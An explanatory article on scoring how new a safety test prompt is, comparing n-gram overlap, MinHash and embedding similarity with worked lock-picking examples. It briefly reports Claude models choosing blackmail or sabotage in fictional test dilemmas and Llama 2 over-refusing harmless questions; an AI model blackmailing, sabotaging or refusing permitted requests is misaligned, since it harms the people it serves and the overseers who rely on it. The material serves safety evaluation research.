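# Lexical and embedding similarity as measures of how new a safety prompt is

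## What does it mean to score how new a safety prompt is?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, gets most of its knowledge from training on a vast body of text. Its developer then trains it further on safety training data, a much smaller set of examples that show how to respond when someone asks for help with something harmful. This data consists of prompts, the requests that users type, together with responses for the model to imitate or ratings of the model's own responses. What counts as a good response varies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI used refusal training for its model o3 and safe-completion training for the later GPT-5 Thinking. A model trained with safe-completion should help as far as it safely can and leave out the details that would enable misuse.

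Developers check whether the training worked by giving the model further prompts and counting how often it responds as it should. They keep these prompts out of the training data, so the tests are called held-out tests. Many of the prompts are jailbreaks, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as attacks by the system's own user that aim to get around restrictions on the model's outputs, such as its tendency to refuse.

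No developer can write a training example for every harmful request, so a model's behaviour must generalize to requests it has not seen. A held-out test measures this only if its prompts differ from the training prompts. Often some of them do not, because safety datasets borrow from the same public sources. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trains models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, found 37 of the 440 base prompts of SORRY-Bench, a public refusal test, in its own training data. It dropped those prompts and all their variants before testing.

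A test prompt that exactly copies training data is easy to score. For any other prompt, a researcher needs a measure of how far it is from the closest text in the training data. The researcher can count shared wording or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. These two methods can give opposite results for the same prompt.

### Why a repeated prompt cannot show generalization

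*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) illustrates the problem with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. Their scores don't show this difference. Similarly, if a model refuses a test prompt that also appeared in its training, it may have learned to refuse requests of that kind or only that exact sentence, and the pass doesn't show which. A failure on a repeated prompt is more informative, because it means the training didn't work even on its own examples.

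Researchers have mostly used tests of knowledge and reasoning to measure how much repeated questions can inflate scores. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) found that 30% of the test questions in three popular datasets had a near-duplicate paraphrase in the training set. Models did far worse on questions they could not have memorized, with a mean absolute difference of 63% between repeated and non-repeated data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers mixed three copies of six mathematics and science tests into a small model's fine-tuning data. The model averaged 53.27% on the tests, compared with 42.47% when it was trained on a clean set of similar size.

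*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that even after exact copies are removed, paraphrases, discussions and synthetic data may remain in the training pipeline and still point toward the right answer. An experiment recounted in *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) supports this. When researchers sorted questions into groups of paraphrases and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set, models performed significantly worse.

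The evidence so far concerns right answers. The most direct evidence on safety behaviour comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Earlier tests had found that Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. The researchers generated tens of thousands of training scenarios structured like the test. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant always behaved well lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses with better ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. But training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out automated audits. The researchers also tried a far smaller set of conversations, much less like the test, in which a user facing a dilemma asks for advice. This set improved the test result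 as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios and did better on a broader assessment.

This is one company's account of its own models, and the scenarios are longer and more elaborate than an ordinary prompt. The training scenarios resembled the test in structure but were not copies of it, so a count of shared words might well have rated the test as new. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly reports that extra training on documents about well-behaved AI and on documents about badly behaved AI had different effects close to the training data, but that the gap closed further away from it.

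Models do not always score better on test items that are close to their training data, however. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of the earlier language models GPT-3 and PaLM found mostly small differences in performance between contaminated and clean test items. Contamination here means any leakage of test data into training data. When a test prompt is close to the training set, a pass does not prove that the model relied on recall, but there is no longer a reason to count it as evidence of generalization.

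### The novelty score

Let *x* be a test prompt, *D* the safety training set, and sim a function that takes two prompts and returns 1 if they are identical and a lower value, usually no lower than 0, the less alike they are. The novelty score of *x* is

novelty(*x*) = 1 − max sim(*x*, *t*), with the maximum taken over all prompts *t* in *D*.

In practice, a test prompt's novelty score is one minus its similarity to the nearest training prompt, meaning the training prompt most similar to it. If that similarity is 0.9, the novelty score is 0.1, and an exact copy of a training prompt scores 0.

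The formula uses the maximum because a single near-copy is enough for recall, and an average over 50,000 training prompts would barely reflect it. With a maximum, however, adding prompts to *D* can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so the same test will tend to look less new against a larger training set, regardless of what the model has learned from it.

The formula does not specify the similarity function, sim. Changing the function can change both the score and which training prompt counts as nearest. A novelty score therefore has little meaning unless its author names both the similarity function and the training set. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, similarly argues that a statement that a check detected no contamination holds only for the method used and the data the auditor could see.

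Computing a novelty score requires access to the training data. Ravaut and colleagues separate open-data detection, where the training set is known, from closed-data detection, where an outsider can only study the model's behaviour. The novelty score belongs to the open case. Open-data methods usually check whether the training and test sets share any items, and the score gives a degree instead of a yes or no. Developers can compute it, as can anyone who works with public safety datasets, but outsiders cannot compute it for a model whose maker keeps the safety data private.

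Even a developer with full access learns only about *D*. The prompt may have appeared in the general text the model was trained on before any safety training, and a high novelty score cannot rule this out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have had only this earlier training, on 20 benchmarks. It found that some wrote out complete test questions, with options and answers, that appeared nowhere in their input.

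*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a study of how to detect harmful prompts, applied this idea without naming it. Its researchers suspected that their training and test sets were too alike, so they selected 412 test prompts that shared very few word pairs with the training data. Detection fell by 2 to 3 points of F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They concluded that overlap gives a modest advantage but does not explain most of the performance. This conclusion is reasonable, but the selected prompts also had to use a framing absent from the training data, so the drop cannot be attributed to wording alone. Prompts chosen this way may also be harder to classify.

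### Topic, harmful intent and surface

*HARC* (2026), which proposes a method of safety training, reports that one training set used in its comparisons "overlaps in topic but not in exact prompt" with its tests. The test prompts could still be the training requests in other words, which would be less reassuring than if they were quite different requests on the same topic.

Prompts can differ in topic, harmful intent and surface. The topic is what a prompt is about, such as locks or medicines, whether or not the request is harmful. The harmful intent is the harmful goal that an answer would serve, such as getting into someone else's house. The surface is how the request reaches the model, including its wording, language and framing. Framing is any text placed around the request, such as a story or a role for the model to play. Language is part of the surface because a translated request is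 still the same request, though counting shared words will usually miss the match. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a model for screening prompts, reports that its own scan for repeated test items cannot detect items repeated only in translation.

A prompt's wording is not a reliable guide to its intent. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) notes that a malicious request can hide inside a fictional scenario or a long narrative, while an innocent one may contain alarming words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests the second case with 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary. It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits, such as changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person. A benign twin is a harmless prompt that shares its topic and most of its wording with a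 harmful one.

Benign twins, which are safe prompts worded like harmful ones, expose models that react to words. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it refused a question about where to buy a can of coke. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to certain words or phrases. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) connects such errors to the training data. In the models' internal representations, the harmless queries that models refused were closer to cues taken from harmful training prompts than the harmless queries they answered were.

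The unsafe half of such a test also matters, because a model that answers everything would never refuse a safe question. In *PsychoSafe*, the fine-tuned model refused few of the safe XSTest questions, but it refused only 17.0% of the unsafe ones, down from 59.0% before fine-tuning. It had still learned the intended behaviour well on prompts like those in its training data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model trained on fixed refusals did better on the same questions, refusing 9.2% of the safe ones and 76.0% of the unsafe ones.

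Pairs like these also show how to separate the three respects experimentally. If researchers collect harmful and harmless prompts independently, the harmful ones may be more technical or more specific, which makes it unclear what a model is reacting to. To avoid this, *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 115 sets of prompts. Each set presents one task in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions, with four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. The three versions therefore differ in intent but share a task, while the paraphrases differ only in wording. Researchers can test a similarity function on the same two comparisons.

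### Four prompts about a front door

Suppose that a safety training set contains the prompt T below, paired with a refusal. P, C and W are candidates for a test.

| Prompt | Text | Topic | Harmful intent | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (in training) | "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door?" | – | – | – |
| P (paraphrase) | "What is a way into the house next door without a key?" | as in T | as in T | different wording |
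| C (benign twin) | "How do I pick the lock on my own front door?" | as in T | none | almost the wording of T |
| W (wrapped) | T, word for word, inside a 300-word story | as in T, plus the matter of the story | as in T | new framing |

A score that tracked intent would stay low when only the wording, language or framing changes, and would rise when a harmful purpose is replaced by a harmless one. Assume that T is the nearest training prompt in every case. P and W should then score close to 0, because they make a request that the model has already learned to refuse. C should score clearly higher, because although it differs from T by little more than one word, that word changes how the model should respond.

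Such a score would have to do more than sort prompts into harmful and harmless. A question about forging the neighbour's signature is as harmful as T, but it should still count as new because an answer would serve a different goal.

The examples are tidier than real prompts. T could come from someone whose neighbour is locked out and has asked for help, C could come from a burglar who lies about whose door it is, and T names a method while P doesn't. A similarity function uses only the text, and so do human annotators. Ferrao and colleagues asked people to infer the user's intent from the prompt alone and then judge whether the prompt was harmful. On prompts chosen for their difficulty, the annotators' agreement on the safe or harmful label had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The expected ranking of P, W and C assumes the ordinary reading of each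 sentence, and near the boundary between harmful and harmless there may be no ranking that everyone accepts.

Not every researcher wants a score that tracks intent. Someone who tests whether a refusal survives rewording needs prompts that keep the intent of T but change its words. P counts as new for that purpose, and filtering by a score that rates it near 0 would remove it from the test. W is just as useful to someone who studies framing. C would count as hardly new because its wording is nearly identical to T's.

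## How do n-gram overlap and MinHash measure shared wording?

Lexical similarity measures how many words or characters two prompts share, regardless of meaning. A program cleans up both texts, cuts each into short overlapping pieces and counts the pieces they have in common. Researchers turn that count into a score in several ways, and for short prompts the choice of method can greatly change the result.

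### Cutting a prompt into n-grams

Normalization, the clean-up step, removes differences that the researcher wants to ignore. Andrei Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997), which introduced MinHash, assumes a program that reduces each document to a standard sequence of tokens. Two documents that differ only in capitals, punctuation or formatting then give the same sequence. A token is whatever unit the researcher counts, such as a letter, a word or one of the word pieces a language model splits its input into. The rules for normalization depend on the language. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model, merged variant forms of Arabic letters and ignored diacritics before looking for matches.

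Too much normalization creates false matches. *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of a data-mining textbook, compares a sentence about a plane ready for "touch down" with one about a quarterback who scored a "touchdown". The sentences share the nine-character string "touchdown" only if the program deletes the spaces.

The program then lists each text's n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. A text of *m* words has *m* − *n* + 1 of them. In lower case and without punctuation, the training prompt T from the earlier example reads "how do i pick the lock on my neighbours front door". It has 11 words and therefore nine trigrams (n-grams of three words), from "how do i" to "neighbours front door". The program can count every occurrence of a repeated n-gram or list it once. The calculations below list it once, but the choice makes little difference for one-line prompts because they rarely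 repeat a phrase.

Setting *n* = 1 ignores word order, so any rearrangement of a sentence counts as a perfect match. A larger *n* preserves more of the order but, as Broder notes, may be over-sensitive to small edits, because changing one token affects *n* n-grams. *Finding Similar Items* recommends making n-grams long enough that any particular one is unlikely to appear in any particular document. For character n-grams, it suggests *n* = 5 for emails and *n* = 9 for research articles.

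### Jaccard similarity, containment and token coverage

Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of n-grams,

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The benign twin C, which asks about "my own front door", also has nine trigrams. It shares six with T, from "how do i" to "lock on my". The two prompts contain 9 + 9 − 6 = 12 distinct trigrams, so their Jaccard similarity is 6/12, or 0.5. If T is the nearest training prompt, C's novelty score is 0.5. The paraphrase P, which asks for a way into the house next door without a key, shares the words "the" and "door" with T but no trigram. Its novelty score is 1, the highest possible.

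These values depend heavily on *n*. The similarity of T and C is 0.83 for single words, 0.5 for trigrams, 0.14 for 8-grams and 0 for longer *n*-grams. The values also depend on normalization. If the program replaced the apostrophe in "neighbour's" with a space instead of deleting it, T would gain a word and the trigram similarity would fall to 0.46.

Jaccard similarity also depends on the length of the texts. Suppose two texts of *m* words differ in a single word that is not too close to either end. They share *m* − 2*n* + 1 n-grams out of *m* + 1 distinct ones, so their Jaccard similarity is (*m* − 2*n* + 1)/(*m* + 1). For trigrams, this is 0.5 when the texts have 11 words and 0.98 when they have 300. With a cut-off of 0.8, which might be sensible for web pages, a long prompt with one word changed would therefore count as a duplicate, while a one-line prompt with the same change would count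 as new.

Jaccard similarity also falls when one text is much longer than the other. Suppose W, the story with T inside it, has 300 words and no repeated trigrams. It then has 298 trigrams, including all nine from T, so its Jaccard similarity to T is 9/298, or about 0.03. By this measure W is almost entirely new, even though it contains the training prompt word for word.

Containment avoids this by dividing by the size of only one set. The containment of *A* in *B* is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|, so the containment of T in W is 9/9, or 1. The order matters, because the containment of W in T is still only 0.03.

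Tools for decontamination, the removal of training items that duplicate test items, usually search long training documents for a short test question, so they measure the containment of the test item. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on Nvidia's language models, divides the number of shared 8-grams and 13-grams by the number in the benchmark question. But in W the test prompt is long and the training prompt is short, so the usual formula gives the misleading 0.03.

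Measuring the containment of the training prompt in the test prompt fixes this, but a training prompt as short as "tell me how to do it" could be fully contained in many unrelated long prompts. Because the novelty score uses the maximum, those long prompts would all score 0.

Token coverage is the share of a text's tokens that lie inside at least one matching n-gram. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, trace it to the developers of GPT-3 and contrast it with the share of the text's n-grams that match, which the developers of PaLM used. The two measures can differ widely on short texts. T and C have one 8-gram in common, "how do i pick the lock on my", which covers 8 of C's 11 words (73%) but is one of C's four 8-grams (25%).

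This difference can determine whether a prompt stays in a test. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, searched for benchmark questions in several widely used post-training datasets, which teach a model to follow instructions. They flagged a question if matches found with a sliding 8-gram window covered over 50% of its tokens. If we count words instead of tokens, that rule flags the harmless C as a duplicate of T but passes P, which makes the same harmful request as T. PaLM's rule, which required over 70% of the n-grams to match, would pass both.

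Weerawardhena and colleagues report a similar real match. A benchmark question asks whether a certain model of crane could lift Mount Everest, and a training prompt asks the same about Mount Emei in China. Flagging this pair is defensible because the reasoning and the answer are the same for both mountains. In C, the changed word makes the request harmless, but the rule cannot distinguish the two cases.

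GPT-3's version of coverage also differs from a novelty score in counting a token as covered if the n-gram around it occurs anywhere in the training data. A new prompt made up of stock phrases can therefore score high without resembling any single training prompt. A novelty score limits this problem by comparing the test prompt with one training prompt at a time. To address the same problem, Singh and colleagues tried counting only the longest matching stretch. They judged each measure by how far a model's score on the whole test exceeded its score on the items that the measure marked as clean, and the longest match gave the best signal overall.

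### BLEU, ROUGE-L and rarity weights

Researchers sometimes use BLEU and ROUGE-L, two scores designed for judging machine translations and summaries. BLEU calculates the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in a reference text, usually for each length from one to four words. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and applies a penalty if the first text is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the lengths of the two texts.

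The table shows each test prompt's similarity to T under these measures. BLEU uses T as the reference, and ROUGE-L is the F1 version, which accounts for the lengths of both prompts.

| Measure | P (paraphrase) | C (benign twin) | W (wrapped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigram Jaccard | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Containment of T's trigrams in the test prompt | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Containment of the test prompt's trigrams in T | 0 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
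| 8-gram coverage of the test prompt | 0 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

A score that tracked intent would put P and W near 1 and C clearly lower. Every measure in the table scores C much higher than P, and only the containment of T gives W a high score. Only ROUGE-L gives P a score above zero, because P and T share the words "the" and "door".

All of these measures treat a stock phrase such as "how do i" as equal to a distinctive one. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a tool called decon that gives rare n-grams more weight. The tool first builds an index that links each n-gram in the test items to the items that contain it. It then samples n-grams from a training document and looks them up. When it finds a match, it moves left and right through the document, collecting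 further matches, and drops a test item once 11 n-grams have failed to match. The overlap is

O = (sum of idf over the shared n-grams) / (sum of idf over all the test item's n-grams).

Here idf is inverse document frequency, a weight that is higher for n-grams found in fewer documents. The formula is a weighted version of the test item's containment, so it would also give W a low score.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts, "how do i" occurs in 200 of them, and each of C's other trigrams occurs only in C. Idf is commonly defined as the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the n-gram, so "how do i" has a weight of 1.6 and the others 6.9. Weighting lowers C's overlap with T from 0.67 to 0.64. The weights reduce the overlap caused by common openings, but they have little effect on a benign twin, which usually shares the harmful prompt's distinctive words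 too.

The tool scores questions, answers and any accompanying passages separately, then combines the results, with most of the weight on the question. A safety prompt usually has no fixed answer, so its score would rest on the question alone. *Olmo 3* states that short texts should need stronger matches because they carry less information. However, one of the printed formulas does the opposite, leaving the overlap unchanged for matches of up to 20 tokens and reducing it by up to 20% for longer ones. The formula may have been meant to lower the required score instead of the overlap, which would fit the stated aim. A separate penalty does reduce the scores of short items, except for perfect matches.

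Other developers have used decon with different settings. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes searching with 8-token n-grams and removing documents that scored 0.85 or more. The default is five tokens, so a match needed a longer overlap. Most of the removed matches were near-exact copies. *Jais 3* also uses 8-token n-grams but keeps the default cut-off of 0.8. A statement that a dataset passed a decon check is therefore hard to interpret without the settings.

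### How MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity

Comparing every pair of texts becomes slow as a collection grows. *Finding Similar Items* gives the example of a million documents, which form about half a trillion pairs and would take almost six days to compare at one microsecond each. MinHash shortens each comparison by replacing a text's set of n-grams with a short list of numbers called a signature. Broder tested the approach on more than 30 million web pages collected for the AltaVista search engine.

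MinHash uses a hash function, which gives each n-gram a number that looks random but is always the same for that n-gram. It applies the function to every n-gram in two texts, keeps only the smallest number from each text, and checks whether the two numbers are equal.

The chance that the two minimums are equal is the Jaccard similarity of the texts. Of all the n-grams that occur in at least one text, one has the smallest number, and because the numbers are effectively random, each n-gram is equally likely to be that one. If it occurs in both texts, it is the minimum of both, so the minimums are equal. If it occurs in only one, the other text's minimum must be larger. The minimums are therefore equal with probability |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|. For T and C, six of the 12 trigrams occur in both prompts, so the chance is 0.5. This ignores collisions, in which two n-grams receive the same number,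 but these are rare if the range of numbers is large enough.

A single comparison gives only a yes or a no, so the program repeats the process with *k* different hash functions. The signature is the list of *k* minimums, and the share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the Jaccard similarity *s*. Each position agrees independently with probability *s*, so the standard error of the estimate is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*k*). At *s* = 0.5 with 128 hash functions, the standard error is 0.044, and about 95% of estimates will fall between 0.41 and 0.59. The error is largest at *s* = 0.5 and shrinks as *s* approaches 0 or 1.

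Broder's original version keeps a fixed number of the smallest values from one random ordering, instead of one minimum from each of many hash functions. He considered 100 values reasonable and 200 more than enough. If a text has fewer n-grams than the fixed number, the program keeps all their values, and the comparison is exact apart from collisions.

Most safety prompts are that short. T has nine trigrams, so a signature of 128 numbers would take more space than the set it replaces and would add random error. Comparing 2,000 test prompts with 50,000 training prompts means 100 million comparisons, which would take under two minutes at the speed assumed in the textbook. A researcher can therefore calculate the exact Jaccard similarity for a dataset of this size. MinHash is useful when the search extends to the billions of documents used in a model's earlier training.

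MinHash shares Jaccard similarity's weakness when lengths differ. Anyone who knows the sizes of both sets can convert a Jaccard estimate into a containment estimate, but the conversion magnifies the error. For T and W, a standard error of 0.015 in the Jaccard estimate becomes about 0.5 in the containment estimate, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. Broder similarly warns that another type of sketch can estimate containment but is error-prone when a very short document is compared with a much longer one. *INFUSER* (2026), which checks a collection of documents against an instruction-tuning dataset, describes a separate containment pass alongside a MinHash-style search.

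### Using bands to find likely matches

Signatures make each comparison faster, and banding reduces the number of comparisons. Banding divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers, and the program compares two texts only if their signatures match on every number in at least one band.

The probability of this follows in a few steps. Two texts with Jaccard similarity *s* agree on all *r* numbers in a given band with probability *s*^*r*. They fail to do so with probability 1 − *s*^*r*, and they fail in all *b* bands with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The chance that the program selects the pair is therefore

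1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

*Finding Similar Items* gives the chance of selecting a pair when using 20 bands of five numbers each. The chance is 0.6% at a similarity of 0.2, 47% at 0.5, and 99.96% at 0.8. Adding numbers to each band lowers the chance, while adding bands raises it.

*Olmo 3* uses 26 bands of 11 numbers to remove near-duplicate web pages, with a target Jaccard similarity of 0.8. By the formula, these bands select about 90% of pairs at 0.8 but only about 1% at 0.5. A second stage calculates actual similarities to remove false matches, but it cannot recover pairs that the bands did not select.

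Such a miss always makes the test prompt look newer than it is, because the program compares it with a less similar training prompt instead of the nearest one. With 20 bands of five numbers, a search would miss T as a match for C slightly more than half the time.

### Why rules for long documents behave badly on one-line prompts

Many published overlap rules use 13-grams. In *Tmax* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, a training task counts as overlapping if it shares any run of 13 tokens with a test task. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which concerns synthetic textbooks, applies a similar rule to Chinese and English text and acknowledges that the rule detects only verbatim overlap. Such rules make sense for long documents because two documents rarely share 13 words in a row by chance.

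A one-line prompt may not contain 13 words. T has only 11, so a rule that looks for shared 13-word sequences cannot flag even an exact copy of it. If the rule counts word pieces instead, T may be just long enough, but almost any edit would remove the match. The same rule can be too sensitive on long prompts. Two 300-word prompts that open with the same role-play instructions would count as overlapping even if the requests that followed were unrelated.

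Shorter n-grams help, but the result of an 8-gram rule still depends on where an edit falls. An 11-word prompt has four 8-grams, and the fourth to eighth words belong to all of them. C differs from T in the ninth word, so the two still share one 8-gram and the 50% rule flags C. Changing "lock" to "latch" in T instead would leave the request practically the same but break all four 8-grams, so the rule would not flag it. The trigram Jaccard similarity to T is 0.5 in both cases.

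Singh and colleagues' experiments also favour shorter n-grams. Across 13 benchmarks and seven models, they found that n-grams longer than eight tokens missed contamination that affected scores. However, they tested nothing shorter than eight tokens, and they searched the models' general training data for benchmark questions instead of comparing short prompts with each other. The case against using 13-grams for one-line prompts therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic above.

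Reducing *n* further produces chance matches again. *Optimsyn* (2026), a study of synthetic training data, measures the share of a test item's tokens covered by matching 5-grams and reports results at a cut-off of 0.3. "How do I pick the best paint for my front door?" shares the 5-gram "how do i pick the" with T. The match covers 5 of its 11 words, or 45%, which is above the cut-off, so a rule with these settings would flag this question about paint as a duplicate of a question about breaking in.

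Some developers vary the rule with the length of the text. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorization, requires an exact match of the whole text for passages of up to 40 tokens. For longer passages, it searches for runs half as long as the passage. The rule for short passages would catch an exact copy of T, but not C or a version of T with one word changed. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which trains a model to prove theorems, sets a minimum length to avoid false alarms from generic statements. It counts an informal problem as a confirmed match only if the complete statement is identical and has at least 12 content tokens. With words as tokens, T would be one token short, so even an exact copy would not count.

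## How does embedding distance to the nearest training prompt work?

The paraphrase P makes the same request as the training prompt T but shares no three-word sequence with it, so a rule based on shared phrases will count P as new. Researchers use embedding distance to look for such pairs. A sentence encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The researcher compares the test prompt's embedding with that of every training prompt. The nearest training prompt is the one whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

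Whether P lands close to T depends on the encoder, and especially on the pairs of texts that its developers used to train it.

### From a prompt to one vector

The encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, usually word pieces, and looks up a starting vector for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. By the last layer, the vector for "lock" in T differs from the vector for "lock" in a sentence about a canal.

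The encoder now has one vector per token, and pooling combines them into one vector for the whole prompt. Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, the model card of a general-purpose encoder from a popular software library, gives code that averages the token vectors, a method called mean pooling. The code then divides the average by its length, so every embedding has length 1 and embeddings differ only in direction. Developers call this step normalization too, but it is unrelated to the text clean-up that precedes n-gram matching.

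Many newer encoders start from a large language model, which normally uses causal attention. Each token then receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps causal attention, adds an end-of-text token and uses its final vector as the embedding. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues, 2025) instead lets every token receive information from both directions and then uses mean pooling. This encoder has 32 layers and 7.5 billion parameters (NVIDIA, *llama-embed-nemotron-8b* model card, 2025).

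*NV-Embed* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2024) also uses attention in both directions but adds a layer before the averaging. This layer rebuilds each token's vector as a weighted mix of 512 vectors learned in training.

| Encoder | Starting model | Attention | Pooling | Numbers per embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | MPNet | both directions | mean | 768 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3 | earlier tokens only | last token | 4,096 |
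| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | Llama-3.1-8B | both directions | mean | 4,096 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | Mistral 7B | both directions | extra layer, then mean | 4,096 |

In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released a newer encoder of about 8 billion parameters that also combines bidirectional attention with mean pooling. It is hard to tell how much these choices matter because, as *Pooling And Attention* (2024) points out, developers also use different training data, which may explain some of the difference in performance.

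### How contrastive training decides which texts are close

Developers usually train sentence encoders by contrastive learning. Each training example has an anchor text, a positive text that belongs with it and one or more negative texts that don't. Training adjusts the encoder so that the anchor's embedding moves closer to the positive's and further from the negatives'. Babakhin and colleagues use a formula called the InfoNCE loss, and Zhang and colleagues use a variant of it. For an anchor *q* and a positive *d*⁺,

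loss = −log [ exp(sim(*q*, *d*⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(*q*, *d*)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives, and sim is cosine similarity. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences. When the positive scores well above every negative, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0.

Suppose an encoder with τ = 0.05 gives the positive a similarity of 0.8 and a single negative 0.6. The fraction is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98. If the similarities were 0.5 and 0.3, the fraction would be the same, because it depends only on the difference between them. The loss rewards the encoder for ranking texts correctly, but it does not determine what similarity a paraphrase or an unrelated text should have.

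The choice of negatives also matters. The developers of all-mpnet-base-v2 used the other sentences in each randomly sampled batch as negatives. Most of these are about other topics, so the encoder can often find the right match from the topic alone. Hard negatives resemble the anchor but are not correct matches for it. Babakhin and colleagues find them with existing encoders and keep only texts whose similarity to the anchor is below 95% of the positive's, because a text above that limit may be an unlabelled correct match. Zhang and colleagues ignore any negative that scores more than 0.1 above the positive.

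These precautions could remove the examples that would train an encoder to recognize benign twins. If T were the anchor and P its positive, C might well score above the limit because it repeats nearly all of T's words. The rule would then discard C, and the encoder would get no example that pushed C's embedding away from T's. Only tests on trained encoders can show whether they separate such pairs anyway.

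### Paraphrases, answers and instructions

Pairs of duplicate questions are the training data best suited to a novelty score, because they train an encoder to place two wordings of one question close together. The training data for all-mpnet-base-v2 includes 77 million such pairs from the WikiAnswers site, but these make up less than 7% of its 1.17 billion pairs. In most pairs, the two texts are related but not equivalent. Reddit comments account for 62% of the total, and much of the rest pairs a question with its answer, a title with its abstract, or a paper with one that it cites. These shares are only a rough guide to what shaped the encoder, because the developers sampled the datasets at different rates.

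Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* lists a more specialized family of encoders, trained on 215 million question-answer pairs. In its example, "How big is London" has a similarity of 0.61 to a sentence giving the city's population, 0.47 to one about its financial district and 0.27 to one about British exports. That order suits a search engine, which matches questions with answers, but a novelty score compares one request with another.

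The same page describes LaBSE, which works well for finding translations in 109 languages but less well for comparing sentences that are not translations of each other. A researcher could use it to look for test prompts that repeat a training prompt in another language.

The newest encoders learn from several kinds of pairs and take an instruction that names the task. Babakhin and colleagues paired queries with relevant documents for search, texts with the names of their correct categories for classification, and texts with similar meanings for similarity tasks. Language models generated 8.4 million of their 16.1 million pairs. Zhang and colleagues relied more heavily on generated data, with about 150 million pairs in their first stage. For the second stage, they selected about 12 million pairs with a similarity above 0.7.

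The instruction given to the embedding model can distort a novelty score. In search, developers add it to the query but not to the documents. If a researcher enters the test prompt as a query and the training prompts as documents, a test prompt identical to a training prompt will generally get a different embedding from it, and so a novelty score above 0. Babakhin and colleagues avoid this in similarity tasks by putting the same instruction before every text. Lee and colleagues leave the instruction's tokens out of the pooling, but this does not solve the problem because those tokens still affect the others through attention.

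Leaderboards offer limited help in choosing an encoder. On a multilingual benchmark of 131 tasks in October 2025, llama-embed-nemotron-8b ranked first under a voting system that treats each task as a voter, but Qwen3-Embedding-8B had the higher average score and did better on the similarity tasks (81.1 against 79.4). Similarity tasks are closer to novelty scoring than search tasks are, but a researcher would still need to check the encoder on pairs of safety prompts.

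### Cosine similarity and nearest-neighbour search

The cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where *u* · *v* is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both have length 1, it is simply the dot product.

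For such embeddings, cosine similarity also determines the Euclidean distance *d*, the straight-line distance between the two points:

*d*² = ‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖² − 2(*u* · *v*) = 2 − 2cos(*u*, *v*).

For embeddings scaled to unit length, Euclidean distance falls as cosine similarity rises, so both give the same nearest training prompt. But a cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.1 and a Euclidean distance of about 0.45, so a result reported only as "distance" is ambiguous.

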